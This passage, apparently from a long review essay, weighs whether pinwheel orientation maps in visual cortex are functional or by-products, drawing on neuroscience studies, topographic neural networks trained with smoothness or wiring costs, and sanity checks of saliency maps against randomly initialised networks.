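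These models explain how a cortex can adapt to its surroundings. They predict that more cortex will respond to common inputs, and kittens that see stripes of only one orientation devote up to twice as much cortex to that orientation as to the perpendicular one. The models also fit an experiment in which researchers rerouted the eye's output to what would have been auditory cortex, and an orientation map formed there.

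To test whether the map itself helps the learning, one can run what is in effect a prevention experiment in simulation, by setting h to zero for every neuron except the winner. Neighbours then have no influence on each other, so no map forms. The model becomes an ordinary clustering algorithm, yet it still learns a realistic set of edge detectors. So do two other methods that don't use neighbours, sparse coding (which lets only a few neurons be active at once) and independent component analysis (which makes their activities statistically independent).

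The neurons do have to compete in some way, so that they do not all learn the same thing. Wilson and Bednar suggest that evolution made the competition local because a rule that each neuron excites its neighbours and inhibits cells further away takes far less genetic information to encode than a separate specification for every neuron. On this account, the map is a by-product of a useful growth process.

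### The shortest wires

Textbooks usually explain maps as a way to save wiring, an explanation theorists also suggest for columns. The most explicit version is a 2001 simulation by Alexei Koulakov and Dmitri Chklovskii. They gave every neuron on a sheet a random preferred angle and fixed how many connections each must make to neurons with similar and dissimilar preferences. For example, a neuron might need five partners whose angles differ from its own by less than 10 degrees and three that differ by 10 to 20 degrees. The program connected each neuron to the nearest cells that met its quota and added up the length of wire. Then it repeatedly changed the preferred angle of a random neuron, keeping the change if the total fell and usually undoing it if the total rose.

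The final layout depended on how many partners each neuron needed at each angle. When neurons needed equal numbers at every angle, the salt-and-pepper layout needed the least wiring. As the requirement shifted towards similar partners, smooth bands of changing preference appeared, and when nearly all partners had to be similar, the bands broke up into pinwheels. The same principle thus produces both the salt-and-pepper layout found in rats and the pinwheels found in cats.

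Wilson and Bednar object that this explanation is incomplete. The simulation shows that a map saves wire if neurons with similar preferences need to connect, but the modellers assumed that need. Unless connecting similar neurons has a benefit, there is no reason to have those wires.

Rodents are also a problem for the wiring theory, which would explain their salt-and-pepper layout if their neurons connected without regard to preferred angle. *Interneuron and glial mechanisms underlying V1 orientation map dynamics* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that excitatory neurons in rodents, too, connect preferentially to cells with similar responses. It also describes weak clusters of similar neurons in mice, far smaller than a pinwheel. The wiring theory could still be right if this preference is weaker in rodents than in cats, or if, as one later model proposes, the same preference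 produces a map only in a cortex with enough neurons. The agouti's 12 million neurons count against the second explanation.

### Moving every neuron

Wilson and Bednar use a thought experiment to isolate what the layout contributes. They imagine moving every neuron in a cortex with a pinwheel map to a random place, stretching the connections so that each cell keeps exactly the same partners. The rearranged cortex needs much more wire, and they ask whether it has lost the ability to compute anything.

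Rearranging the neurons while keeping their connections would not change the computation if signals arrived in the same condition however far they travelled, because each neuron would get the same inputs and give the same outputs. Layout can matter to the computation only if distance changes the signal systematically, for instance by weakening it, adding noise or delaying it. Delay is a serious candidate. A tree shrew's V1 covers about 60 square millimetres, and two random points in a square of that area are on average 4 millimetres apart. A signal would take 40 milliseconds to cover that distance along the slowest fibres in the cortex, which conduct at about 10 centimetres per second. But delays would give the original layout a computational advantage only if they carried information, not if they varied at random from one connection to the next.

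Even if the answer is no, a map that helped animals survive by shortening the connections between neurons could still have a function in the selected-effect sense.

The thought experiment also depends on keeping the finished connections. A growing brain does not start with a list of partners for each cell and may use position to choose them. Hubel and Wiesel thought that complex cells get their input from simple cells. In some later models, each complex cell pools all the simple cells nearby, which works only if those simple cells prefer the same angle. Complex cells would keep their tuning if the neurons were scattered after the connections had formed, but if the neurons were scattered beforehand and complex cells still pooled nearby simple cells, they would respond to every angle alike. A map could therefore be necessary for building a circuit even if the finished circuit can run without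 it. Wilson and Bednar mention that these models may provide stronger evidence of function, though the models do not yet explain why a brain should choose partners in this way.

### Delays that carry information

Lloyd Jeffress proposed in 1948 how distance could take part in a computation. Suppose event A triggers a signal at one end of a row of neurons and event B triggers a signal at the other end, and that each neuron in the row fires only when both signals reach it together. If the row has length L, the signals travel at speed v, and B happens a time t after A, they meet at a distance from A's end of

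x = L/2 + v × t/2

Signals from events A and B enter a 1-millimetre row of neurons at opposite ends and travel at 0.1 millimetres per millisecond. If the events are simultaneous, the middle neuron fires. If B comes 4 milliseconds after A, the signals meet 0.7 millimetres from A's end. The position of the active neuron encodes the time difference, up to 10 milliseconds either way. Moving these neurons to random places would destroy the computation even if every connection survived.

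Jeffress's scheme has been most successful as an account of how barn owls locate sounds from the difference in arrival time at the two ears. Wilson and other colleagues have argued that it could also work in rodents, between the barrels of neighbouring whiskers. In both cases, distance in the brain represents one simple quantity. In an orientation map it does not, because the preferred angle changes in circles around the pinwheel centres. For the map to measure how fast an edge rotates, signals would have to travel round each centre rather than spread outwards. The long-range connections in V1 instead jump from one iso-orientation domain to the next one with the same angle, skipping the cells between. Wilson and Bednar knew of no computation in a mammal's cortex that has been shown to need distance on such a map to match similarity of preference.

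### Patterns that form by themselves

Alan Turing showed in 1952 how a uniform tissue can produce spots or stripes through a process called reaction-diffusion. One chemical (the activator) promotes both itself and a second chemical (the inhibitor), which suppresses them both and spreads further. A slight local excess of activator grows into a peak, the inhibitor keeps other peaks from forming nearby, and new peaks form beyond the inhibitor's reach. The spacing of the peaks depends on how far each chemical spreads. In the cortex, short-range excitation and longer-range inhibition between neurons could act as the activator and inhibitor.

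Bard Ermentrout and colleagues tested such a model on whisker barrels in 2009. The model predicted that nerve fibres would form a coffee-bean pattern in small barrels, then a three-pointed star, a baseball and finally a bullseye in progressively larger ones. Given the outlines of real barrels, it closely reproduced the patterns inside them. This is good evidence about how the patterns arise, because it would be odd if barrels of each size needed a different pattern to be useful.

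In Fred Wolf's 2005 model of orientation maps, local excitation and inhibition allow many layouts, including plain stripes. Maps rich in pinwheels are stable only if neurons that prefer similar angles also suppress one another over long distances. Such suppression might be useful in itself, for example to make a tilted line stand out among upright ones. If so, evolution could have favoured the suppression, with pinwheels as a by-product. The model simplifies the anatomy, since the longest sideways connections in V1 excite their targets directly and the suppression probably reaches them through intermediate cells.

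Wilson and Bednar conclude that none of the four theories requires the spatial pattern to be useful, so we cannot reject the possibility that pinwheels are by-products. This does not show that they are by-products. The theories succeed without giving the pattern a use, but most were designed to explain how maps form, not what the rest of the brain does with them.

### A number close to π

Wolf's model also led to a numerical prediction. Counting pinwheels per square millimetre is a poor way to compare species, because some have a coarser pattern than others. Researchers therefore measure the column spacing Λ, the average distance between neighbouring domains that prefer the same angle, and define

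pinwheel density = pinwheels per mm² × Λ²

Jung and colleagues found an average pinwheel density of 2.62 and a spacing of 1.43 millimetres in the tammar wallaby. A square with sides equal to the spacing has an area of 2.04 square millimetres and contains 2.62 pinwheels on average, so there are about 1.28 pinwheels per square millimetre. For the cat they cite a density of 3.09 and a spacing of 1.10 millimetres, which gives 2.55 per square millimetre. The cat has twice as many pinwheels in a given area, but the difference is 18% after allowing for its finer pattern.

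In 2008 Matthias Kaschube, Wolf and colleagues showed that the model predicts a density close to π (about 3.14). Kaschube, Schnabel and colleagues (2010), in *Universality in the Evolution of Orientation Columns in the Visual Cortex*, tested this on real maps from ferrets, tree shrews and galagos (small African primates), whose lineages separated more than 65 million years ago, and found the predicted value in all three. Schottdorf, Keil and colleagues (2015), in *Random Wiring, Ganglion Cell Mosaics, and the Functional Architecture*, reanalysed these data and added cats.

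| Animals | Pinwheel density | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Ferrets | 3.14 | 3.06 to 3.23 |
| Ferrets raised in the dark | 3.30 | 3.16 to 3.42 |
| Tree shrews | 3.08 | 2.99 to 3.16 |
| Galagos | 3.12 | 2.93 to 3.27 |
| Cats | 3.24 | 3.06 to 3.42 |

Pinwheel density in the wallaby fits π less well. The six measured maps give a 95% range of roughly 2.2 to 3.0, which excludes π. The two maps of central vision averaged 2.81. The four from the periphery of the visual field, where wallabies have long bands devoted to horizontal and vertical edges, averaged 2.53. Either π holds only for some branches of the mammals, or something in the wallaby's development lowers the density.

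### Shared use or shared growth?

Distantly related animals might share a number because they inherited it, because it is the best value for seeing, or because their brains grow by the same rules. In a statement from Princeton University, Kaschube said that the shared design "cannot be explained by common descent or common evolutionary pressures", which leaves shared growth rules as the only one of these three explanations not ruled out.

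The argument against descent is that the common ancestor's brain was too small. Keil and Wolf (2011), in *Coverage, continuity, and visual cortical architecture*, note that the whole neocortex of a fossil relative was about 4 millimetres long. The tenrec, a living mammal with a similarly small neocortex, has a visual cortex of only 2 square millimetres. A single full set of orientation columns takes up 0.4 to 1.4 square millimetres, so the ancestor hardly had room for a map. Jung and colleagues, however, suggest that because a marsupial also has pinwheels, the capacity to form them may be older than the split between marsupials and other mammals, and that rodents and rabbits lost it. If they are right, the shared number is partly inherited and so is weaker as independent evidence.

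Keil and Wolf think common pressures are unlikely because ferrets, tree shrews and galagos live in different habitats and use their eyes differently. Brain size does not seem to set the number either. In *Response to comment on "Universality in the evolution of orientation columns"*, Keil, Kaschube and colleagues (2012) found no trend with size across a 40-fold range of body sizes.

Schottdorf and colleagues tested whether any process that lays out angles on a sheet would give about three pinwheels per unit of area, which would make the number uninformative. They used a null model with no coordination between cortical neurons. Some retinal ganglion cells respond to light and others to dark. If a cortical neuron takes its input from whichever ganglion cells are nearby, one light-sensitive cell and one dark-sensitive cell will often dominate, and the line between them determines the angle of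 edge the neuron prefers. In this model, the map is a chance product of how the ganglion cells are spaced.

With ganglion cells in perfect hexagonal grids, this model gives a pinwheel density of 2√3, or about 3.46, above the range for every species in the table. Small irregularities in the grids leave the density unchanged, and larger ones raise it. With the most realistic retinas available, the maps look like filtered random noise, and the density is again too high under any plausible setting. The null model also fails on other measures, such as the distances between neighbouring pinwheels, so random wiring would not produce the observed layout.

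Schottdorf and colleagues conclude that the layout is a signature of optimization. In the model that fits, the developing circuit settles into a stable state of the model's equations, which does not by itself make the layout useful. A soap film likewise settles into the shape with the least area, though that shape has no function. To establish that the layout has a function, one has to name a quantity that matters to the animal and show that the real layout does well on it.

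Keil and Wolf tried this with the leading candidate for a function, the best compromise between coverage and continuity. They worked out mathematically which layouts are optimal in the elastic net, a standard model of that compromise. Under the settings from earlier studies, the optimum was either parallel stripes without pinwheels or a perfectly regular grid of pinwheels. Real maps are neither, so the candidate failed the same test as random wiring. Irregular maps with the right statistics appeared only under extreme settings, where long-range suppression stabilised them, as in Wolf's model.

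A pinwheel density near π is good evidence that pinwheel maps arise through coordinated growth across large stretches of cortex. It does not single out one mechanism, because an abstract by Weigand and Cuntz for the 27th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting (2018) offers a rival account based on wiring. None of these studies measured eyesight, so they don't show whether an animal with 2.6 or 3.5 pinwheels per unit would see any worse.

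### A division of labour

The most direct argument that pinwheels are functional is that their centres and the surrounding iso-orientation domains serve different functions. Zhao and colleagues' review presents this as an established advantage, with domains encoding the exact angle of edges and centres combining several angles, which suits them to textures. Much of the support comes from *Functional implications of orientation maps in primary visual cortex* (Koch, Jin and colleagues, 2016).

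Koch and colleagues slid a row of 32 electrodes, a tenth of a millimetre apart, sideways through V1 in six anaesthetised cats. They scored each recording site from 0 (surrounded by cells that prefer different angles, as at a pinwheel centre) to 1 (surrounded by cells that prefer the same angle). They showed the cats a grating of parallel bars at the site's preferred angle, either alone or with a second grating on top. A second grating usually weakens the response, and it did so more at sites in uniform surroundings. The correlation across 303 sites was 0.35, so the surroundings account for about 12% of the variation in this weakening. Sites in uniform surroundings were also more sharply tuned (a correlation of −0.47 between uniformity and tuning width). The 61 neurons that the researchers could isolate showed the same trends. This matters because an electrode near a pinwheel centre may pick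 up several neurons with different preferences, which would make the site look broadly tuned even if each neuron were sharply tuned.

They reproduced the differences in a model in which every neuron receives excitation from all the cells around it, whatever angle those cells prefer. This excitation strengthens the response to the preferred angle in a uniform neighbourhood, but mixes in other angles at a pinwheel centre. The model predicted that centres would respond relatively well to eight superimposed gratings, and recordings from three more cats confirmed this. In a further simulation, a cell that pooled signals from a domain picked out contours, and one that pooled them from a centre reproduced a texture.

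All of this evidence about the map is correlational. The researchers changed what the cats saw, so they can say what caused a given response, but they did not change the layout. They also did not record from higher visual areas to see whether real cells pool signals from centres and domains separately. In Wilson and Bednar's thought experiment, neurons move but keep their connections. If this were done to the model, the sharply and broadly tuned cells would keep their tuning, and the division of labour between them would remain. The map matters only because the model's neurons connect by distance alone, which makes a pinwheel layout an easy way to produce both kinds of cell.

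That still gives the map a possible role in development. Koch and colleagues suggest that animals without maps can detect moving edges well but should be limited in recognising patterns, though they tested no such animals. If squirrels, which lack these maps, could tell textures apart as well as tree shrews, which have them, that would be strong evidence against the claim. If squirrels did worse, that would be weaker evidence for it, because the two species differ in many other ways.

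### What similar neurons gain by connecting

Nine years after the verdict that maps may be by-products, Wilson took a more favourable view of them. In a conference abstract, *Topological maps are for robust and wiring-efficient dimensionality reduction*, Mendini, Mangan and Wilson (2024) try to explain why neurons with similar preferences should connect, which the wiring theory leaves unexplained. In their simulations, short-range excitation makes the cortex's activity more resistant to noise and reduces its effective dimensionality, roughly the number of independent ways in which it varies.

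A hundred neurons that vary independently have a dimensionality of 100. If they form ten groups of ten, and the activity of the neurons in each group rises and falls together, the dimensionality is about ten. The cortex can then distinguish fewer patterns, but averaging the ten neurons in a group cuts their independent noise to less than a third.

The evidence is entirely computational, but if the simulations carry over to real brains, similar neurons do benefit from connecting to each other, and the wiring theory is no longer circular. By the standard of the thought experiment, though, this benefit comes from the connections. A shuffled cortex with the same connections would be just as resistant to noise, but its wiring would be less efficient. The title credits maps with both robustness and wiring efficiency, but only the efficiency comes from the layout itself.

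### Experiments that change the map

Zhao and colleagues' review describes many interventions on orientation maps, including rerouting the eye's output and raising kittens with stripes. In adult cats, magnetic stimulation followed by exposure to one angle enlarges that angle's territory, and drugs that block inhibition throughout V1 abolish the map altogether. In each case the researchers changed the input or the chemistry and observed what happened to the map. These experiments are therefore strong evidence about how maps arise and what keeps them in place, but they don't show that sight depends on the layout. Blocking inhibition, for instance, also causes epileptic activity, so if a cat saw badly in that state, the loss of the map would be only one possible cause.

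An experiment in ferrets comes closer to separating the layout of the map from the tuning of its cells. *Phosphodiesterase Inhibition Increases CREB Phosphorylation and Restores Orientation Selectivity* reports that ferrets exposed to alcohol early in life had poorer orientation selectivity but still had pinwheels. Their pinwheel density was 4.25 per square millimetre, compared with 3.14 in control ferrets, a difference within the considerable uncertainty of the counts. (The resemblance to pi is a coincidence, because these figures are not adjusted for column spacing.) The drug vinpocetine restored selectivity and left the number of pinwheels similar. Pinwheels can therefore exist without good tuning, just as good tuning exists without pinwheels in rats.

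None of the interventions described here shows that sight depends on the layout. To show that, an experimenter would have to rearrange the preferred angles across V1 without changing how many neurons prefer each angle or how sharply they are tuned, and then test what the animal can see.

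## Training networks with a wiring or smoothness cost

Researchers can rearrange an artificial network freely, which they can't do with the preferred angles in a cat's cortex. They can also run a prevention experiment, training one network with a wiring or smoothness penalty that favours maps and an otherwise identical network without it. Several groups have done this for vision and language, and others have used similar penalties to produce modules.

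### A network on a sheet

An ordinary convolutional network cannot form a cortex-like map, because it applies the same weights at every position in an image. Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, built a network in which every unit has its own weights. They call it an all-topographic neural network, or All-TNN. The units of each of its six layers sit on a flat sheet, and each unit takes its input from a small area of the layer below. Training lowers the sum of two terms:

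total loss = classification error + α × dissimilarity of neighbours' weights

The dissimilarity is the cosine distance between two units' weights, so it depends on the pattern of the weights but not on their overall size. Units with weights (1, 2) and (2, 4) are at distance 0, while units with weights (1, 2) and (2, −1) are at distance 1. The number α sets how much the dissimilarity counts.

Lu and colleagues trained All-TNNs on 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories, with α at 1, 10 or 100. As controls they used the same network with α at 0 and a convolutional network with the same number of units. They trained five copies of each kind from different seeds.

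When α was above zero, the first layer developed a smooth orientation map with pinwheels, and the last layer developed clusters of units that respond to faces, tools or places. Both layers had a salt-and-pepper arrangement when α was zero, so the task and the statistics of natural images are not enough to produce a map in this kind of network. The maps were absent before training, appeared within the first few passes through the photographs, and then changed little while accuracy kept rising.

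Neighbouring units predictably become similar when the loss rewards similarity. The pinwheels and category clusters are more informative, because neither term of the loss specifies them. They seem to be a compromise between classification, which needs varied units, and the smoothness cost, which favours uniform ones. Theories of the cortex describe much the same conflict between coverage and continuity.

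The maps did not improve object recognition. Accuracy was 0.345, 0.360 and 0.358 for α at 1, 10 and 100, compared with 0.369 without the cost. The weakest cost gave the lowest accuracy, so accuracy does not simply fall as smoothness increases. The convolutional network reached 0.432, probably because it learns each feature once and applies it everywhere, so its advantage is little evidence about the effect of maps.

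In Wilson and Bednar's thought experiment, every neuron moves but keeps its connections. Doing this to a trained All-TNN would not change its behaviour, because its output depends only on the weights and on which units connect to which. Training under the smoothness cost could still have led to better weights, and Lu and colleagues report three further results that might suggest it did.

### What the smoothness cost changes besides the layout

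Training can make neighbouring units similar by arranging varied units so that similar ones sit together, or by making the units less varied. Some of the similarity in the All-TNNs arose in the second way. Large areas towards the edge of each layer filled with nearly identical units, while the centre stayed varied. When Lu and colleagues shifted every training photograph 30 pixels down and to the right, the varied region shifted too, so its position depends on which part of the picture contains useful information.

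They then measured how much the preferred angles varied around each point of the first layer and switched off a quarter of the units. In networks with α at 10, removing the most varied quarter lowered accuracy from 0.359 to 0.102, while removing the most uniform quarter lowered it only to 0.291. In the networks without the cost, variety was almost the same everywhere, and removing the more uniform quarter lowered accuracy further (to 0.257) than removing the more varied one (to 0.321).

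This shows that a smooth network concentrates the units it depends on in one region and has units to spare elsewhere, but not that it depends on the map. The varied region is also the region that responds to the object, and shifting the photographs moved both together, so the experiment cannot separate the value of varied units from the value of units that respond to the right part of the picture. A useful control would be to take a network without a map and remove the units that respond to the middle of the picture. The map does help the experimenter identify which units are safe to remove.

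The energy estimate is more favourable to the smoothness cost. Lu and colleagues used a formula that approximates what a network would consume if it were made of biological neurons:

energy = ⅔ × (sum of |weight| × |input|) + ⅓ × (sum of |activation|)

The first part represents the energy used to pass signals across synapses, and the second represents the energy used in firing. After the same amount of training, networks with α at 10 used 36% less energy than networks without the smoothness cost, and networks with α at 100 used 63% less. The convolutional networks used about ten times as much energy as the networks without the smoothness cost.

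But the formula contains no distances, so a scattered All-TNN would have the same energy estimate. The saving therefore comes from the trained weights and activations, not from where the units sit. One could test whether the saving requires a map by penalising energy directly in a network that has no sheet. If that network saved as much energy, the map would be incidental to the saving. Lu and colleagues suggest a related experiment, replacing the smoothness cost with an energy or wiring cost to see whether smooth maps still emerge.

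People recognise some objects better in some parts of the visual field than in others. Lu and colleagues showed 30 people objects from 16 categories for 40 milliseconds at one of 25 positions, and recorded how often the participants named each category correctly at each position. They made the same accuracy maps for the networks and correlated them with the human ones. They also compared only the differences between categories, leaving out whatever all categories have in common, such as better recognition in the centre.

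| Network | Match with human accuracy maps | Match with human differences between categories |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.096 | 0.020 |
| No smoothness cost (α = 0) | 0.235 | 0.081 |
| α = 1 | 0.292 | 0.070 |
| α = 10 | 0.306 | 0.185 |
| α = 100 | 0.333 | 0.153 |
| α = 10, trained without category labels | 0.271 | −0.014 |
| Estimated ceiling, given the noise in the human data | 0.869 | 0.667 |

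On the first measure, the networks without a smoothness cost already achieve about two-thirds of the improvement from the convolutional network to the All-TNN with α at 10. These networks have no map, but unlike the convolutional network, they have separate weights at each position, which lets them learn that, for example, aeroplanes tend to appear high up. On the second measure, the smoothness cost accounts for more than half of the improvement.

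The control without the cost greatly changes how one interprets these numbers. In a preprint with the same main title, Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2023) had left this control out of the human comparison because it had no meaningful topography, and they credited the better match to the All-TNN's "topographic nature". Their comparison included only a convolutional network, so it could not show how much of the match came from dropping shared weights.

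The networks trained without category labels are evidence that the map alone does not explain even the rest. They learned to give similar outputs to two altered copies of the same photograph, and their maps were much like those of the labelled networks and slightly smoother. But the networks did not match the human differences between categories at all. Lu and colleagues suggest that the heavier alterations, which included severe cropping, may have destroyed information about where objects usually appear. A smooth map is therefore not enough to produce a human-like pattern of errors, though it may help when the training data contain the right regularities.

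### Other networks with maps

Before the All-TNN paper appeared, Margalit, Lee and colleagues (2024) described the topographic deep artificial neural network (TDANN) in *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization in Early and Higher Ventral Visual Cortex*. They started from a standard convolutional network, gave every unit a position on a simulated sheet of cortex, and added a loss term that is low when nearby units respond more alike than distant ones. This is a weaker constraint than the All-TNN's, because units with similar weights will respond alike, but units with different weights can also respond alike if they detect things that tend to occur together.

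The TDANN's orientation map had 2.0 to 2.3 pinwheels per unit of area, after adjustment for column spacing, compared with about 3.1 in macaques. A version without the spatial cost had 0.2 to 0.8, and an untrained version had none. The spatial cost also reduced the share of units sharply tuned to one angle, moving it further from the macaque value. The share was 20% to 31% in the TDANN, 35% to 50% without the cost, and 45% in macaque neurons.

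Margalit and colleagues report that the combination of costs that gave the most brain-like maps also gave the most brain-like responses, because it limited the number of independent ways in which the units vary. That benefit is in the responses, as in the simulations by Mendini and colleagues, so it would survive scattering the units. Margalit and colleagues also found that the TDANN keeps the connections between successive areas short, although its loss does not include their length. Unlike the All-TNN's energy saving, this saving in connection length depends on the units' positions, so scattering them would destroy it.

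A smoothness cost does not reproduce every layout found in the brain. *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks* reports that TDANNs reproduce the division between animate and inanimate objects on the underside of the visual cortex, but not a gradient on its outer side that follows how closely objects are related to actions. The network was trained to recognize objects, so it may never have learned the distinctions that gradient reflects. Despite its topographic maps, the TDANN trained with category labels did not match the human accuracy maps in Lu and colleagues' test any better than a plain convolutional network did (0.085), though the two had different training data and architectures.

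Language models have no natural equivalent of the visual field, so any map in them has to come from somewhere else. Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, placed the 784 units of each layer of a small transformer on a 28 by 28 grid. For every pair of units within small neighbourhoods, they measured how strongly the activations correlate and how close the units are (one divided by their distance), and then added this cost for each layer:

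spatial cost = ½ × (1 − correlation between similarity and closeness)

The cost is zero when similarity rises in exact proportion to closeness, and ½ when the two are unrelated. Rathi and colleagues had to give each layer its own random arrangement of positions, because with a shared arrangement the model lowered the cost by passing the same spatial pattern from layer to layer. A smooth map in a late layer might then have been only a copy of an earlier one.

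The model developed clusters of units that prefer verbs and others that prefer nouns. On a scale from 0 (no clustering) to 1 (perfect clustering), it scored 0.48, compared with 0.11 for the same model without the spatial cost. Brain scans scored 0.96, but a scanner averages over many neighbouring neurons, which makes any pattern look smoother. When Rathi and colleagues blurred the models' activations to imitate a scanner, the score rose to 0.81 with the spatial cost and 0.60 without it. Most of the clustering measured in the blurred model without the cost was therefore an artifact of the blurring.

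*Topoformer* (2025) obtains maps in a language model by letting units connect only to nearby units, with no spatial term in the loss, and reports no significant harm to performance. Rathi and colleagues gave it a clustering score of 0.66, higher than their own model's, but found that only about 11% of its units reliably distinguished nouns from verbs. A high clustering score can therefore come from smooth variation that is largely unrelated to the categories being tested.

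The three networks whose designers trained a matching control compare as follows.

| Network | Measure | With the spatial cost | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-TNN (α = 10) | Accuracy on photographs | 0.360 | 0.369 |
| TDANN | Accuracy on photographs | 0.439 | 0.485 |
| TopoLM | Loss on unseen text (lower is better) | 3.075 | 2.966 |
| TopoLM | Grammar test | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| TopoLM | Language tasks after further training | 0.68 | 0.65 |

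The difference in loss means that the model with maps gave the correct next token about 10% less probability on average (a geometric mean), so Rathi and colleagues are generous in concluding that the maps come at "virtually no cost to performance". The model's better score on the last measure may be a real benefit, and Rathi and colleagues suggest that the spatial cost keeps it from overfitting. If so, the benefit comes from restricting the weights, and another restriction might provide it without a map.

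How much accuracy a network loses also depends on how designers impose the cost. *TopoNets* (2025) uses a different smoothness cost and reports substantially higher performance than earlier topographic models with comparably smooth maps, in both vision and language. Some of the earlier loss of accuracy therefore probably came from the method rather than from having a map. To show that maps help, a topographic model would have to outperform the same network trained without the cost, not just other topographic models.

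*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) presents a model that places vision, hearing and language on one sheet. Like most of this work, it describes its smoothness cost as a proxy for minimising wiring. The model produces the sheet's units by passing each transformer layer's activations through additional trained weights, rather than using the transformer's own units directly. Some of the smoothness may therefore lie in those weights and be weak evidence of how the layers themselves are organised.

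### Modules from a cost on connections

Regularity that appears under a connection cost is better evidence about how structure can arise as a by-product than regularity under a smoothness cost, which rewards it directly. Clune and colleagues simulated the evolution of networks that had to detect patterns on the two halves of a small retina, and selection for short wiring made the networks more modular.

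The cost was the sum of the squared lengths of all connections, and selection took it into account only a quarter of the time. In 56% of the runs with the cost, the inputs from the left and right halves ended up in separate modules, which never happened without it. To see why correct answers alone did not produce modules, Clune and colleagues searched for the best network at each combination of modularity and wiring cost. They found perfect networks throughout the range, including many with high wiring costs and no clear modules, so selection for correct answers alone does not favor modules. However, the perfect networks with the lowest wiring costs were highly modular.

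Several controls help identify the cause of the modularity. A cost based on the number of connections instead of their length had much the same effect, so the modules do not depend on distance. Replacing the cost with a random number raised neither modularity nor performance, so the effect did not come merely from selecting for a second objective. The cost even increased modularity on a task that cannot be split into parts, though by less. Finding modules in a network is therefore weak evidence that its task has parts. Connecting the modules to the task requires a further test, such as whether they line up with the two halves of the retina.

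In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) looked for modules in networks trained by gradient descent. A network with three hidden layers of 300 units received two binary numbers, a and b, and was trained to compute a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) at once. The loss penalized the absolute size of the weights. The design did not assign tasks or positions to the units.

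To find out which tasks each weight affected, the researchers set it to zero and measured how much each of the five answers changed. They scored how specialised each layer's important weights were, from 0 (every weight matters equally to all five tasks) to 1 (every weight matters to only one). For the weights leading into the last hidden layer, the median score at the end of training was 0.277 without the penalty and 0.883 with a fairly strong one. The weights leading into the first hidden layer stayed much less specialised, perhaps because all the tasks use the same inputs and can share the early steps.

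Penalising the squared size of the weights, which resembles ordinary weight decay, produced much less specialisation than penalising their absolute size. The absolute penalty keeps pushing small weights until they reach zero, whereas the squared penalty almost stops acting on them. For a weight of 0.01, the slope of the absolute value is 1, while the slope of the square is only 0.02. It would therefore be a mistake to expect strong modules in every network trained with weight decay.

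It is less clear whether the modules help. When Shi and colleagues kept only the weights important for one task, the remaining network did that task nearly as well as the full network and did the others worse. But they measured each accuracy relative to the full network's, which would hide any harm the penalty did to the full network. They also connected the part that does addition to the part that does multiplication, and the result computed a(a + b) without retraining. This also worked in networks trained without the penalty, although their parts were larger and less separate.

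Yuhang Wu and others (2026), whom Shi and colleagues cite, provide better evidence of a benefit. They kept the modular pattern of connections that a network had learned, reset its weights and trained it again. The pattern improved the later learning, especially when the network had little spare capacity. Because the original weights were gone, the benefit came from the structure itself.

### Serving a cost without serving behaviour

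These experiments suggest a third possibility besides functional structure and artifact. A structure can save wiring, energy or connections without changing the system's behaviour. It is not functional by the definition used here, since no behaviour depends on it, but calling it an accident would also be misleading, because the saving is the reason it exists.

Anyone who makes this kind of claim should name the cost and show that the structure itself reduces it. A layout can be tested by moving the units to random positions, keeping their connections and measuring the cost again. This would lengthen the TDANN's wiring between areas, so the layout is what keeps that wiring short. The All-TNN would keep its energy saving, which must therefore come from the weights. Because modules have no layout to randomize, the equivalent test compares modular and non-modular networks that perform equally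 well, as Clune and colleagues did when they mapped the networks with perfect performance by cost.

The cost must also apply to the system being studied. Wiring takes up space in a brain, but the distance between two units on an imaginary sheet has no effect on a network's training unless a researcher adds it to the loss. An ordinary language model has no such sheet, so a wiring cost cannot explain a regularity found in it. Weight decay might, because many training runs use it.

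Saving wire or energy can eventually affect behaviour if the system uses the savings to add units. A brain that needs less wire for each neuron can fit more neurons into the same skull, which may improve its sight. Lu and colleagues compared networks with equal numbers of units, so their comparison could not show this benefit. If energy use grew in proportion to the number of units, an All-TNN with α at 10 could have about 56% more units than a network without the smoothness cost and use the same energy. With equal numbers of units, its accuracy was less than one percentage point lower, and the extra units might well make up for that.

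## Comparing trained networks with random ones

The networks that Lu and colleagues laid out on simulated sheets had no orientation maps before training, so the architecture and starting weights alone could not have produced the maps. Researchers can check almost any regularity against an untrained copy of the network, because the copy takes moments to make.

They can also run it on a score that they treat as a sign of learning. Bayes' rule then gives the score's value as evidence:

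odds of learning afterwards = odds before × (chance of a high score with learning) / (chance of a high score without it)

Suppose that 90% of the patterns a network has learned get a high score, but so do 85% of the patterns in an untrained network. A high score then multiplies the odds that a pattern was learned by only 1.06, which would raise a probability of 50% to about 51%.

### Heat maps that ignore the network

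This kind of check became well known through saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. The simplest method computes how much a small change in each pixel would change the score for the chosen class. A variant called guided backpropagation discards negative gradients as it works backwards from the output to the image, which gives cleaner pictures.

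In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed their saliency maps. The simple gradient maps changed a great deal. The guided backpropagation maps hardly changed, and still outlined the bird in a photograph after randomisation had erased everything the network had learned about birds. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image.

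Convolution is probably why edges show up whether or not the weights have learned anything. Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a network with a single convolutional layer, in which the slope at a pixel depends on which of the nine units around it are active. In a uniform patch of the image, the same units are active around every pixel, so the slope is constant. The slope changes at an edge because the pattern of active units changes there. An ordinary edge detector, which involves no network, produces very similar pictures.

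*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that whether a saliency method passes a comparison with a random network depends on the images. Its tests used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted the right object in trained networks and gave visibly different maps for a random network. In an ordinary photograph, the object that determines the label probably also contributes most of the edges, so a map of edges would look much like a map of what the network used to choose the label. A method can therefore fail the comparison because, on the chosen images, the random network's map happens to resemble the trained network's.

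### How a sparse autoencoder works

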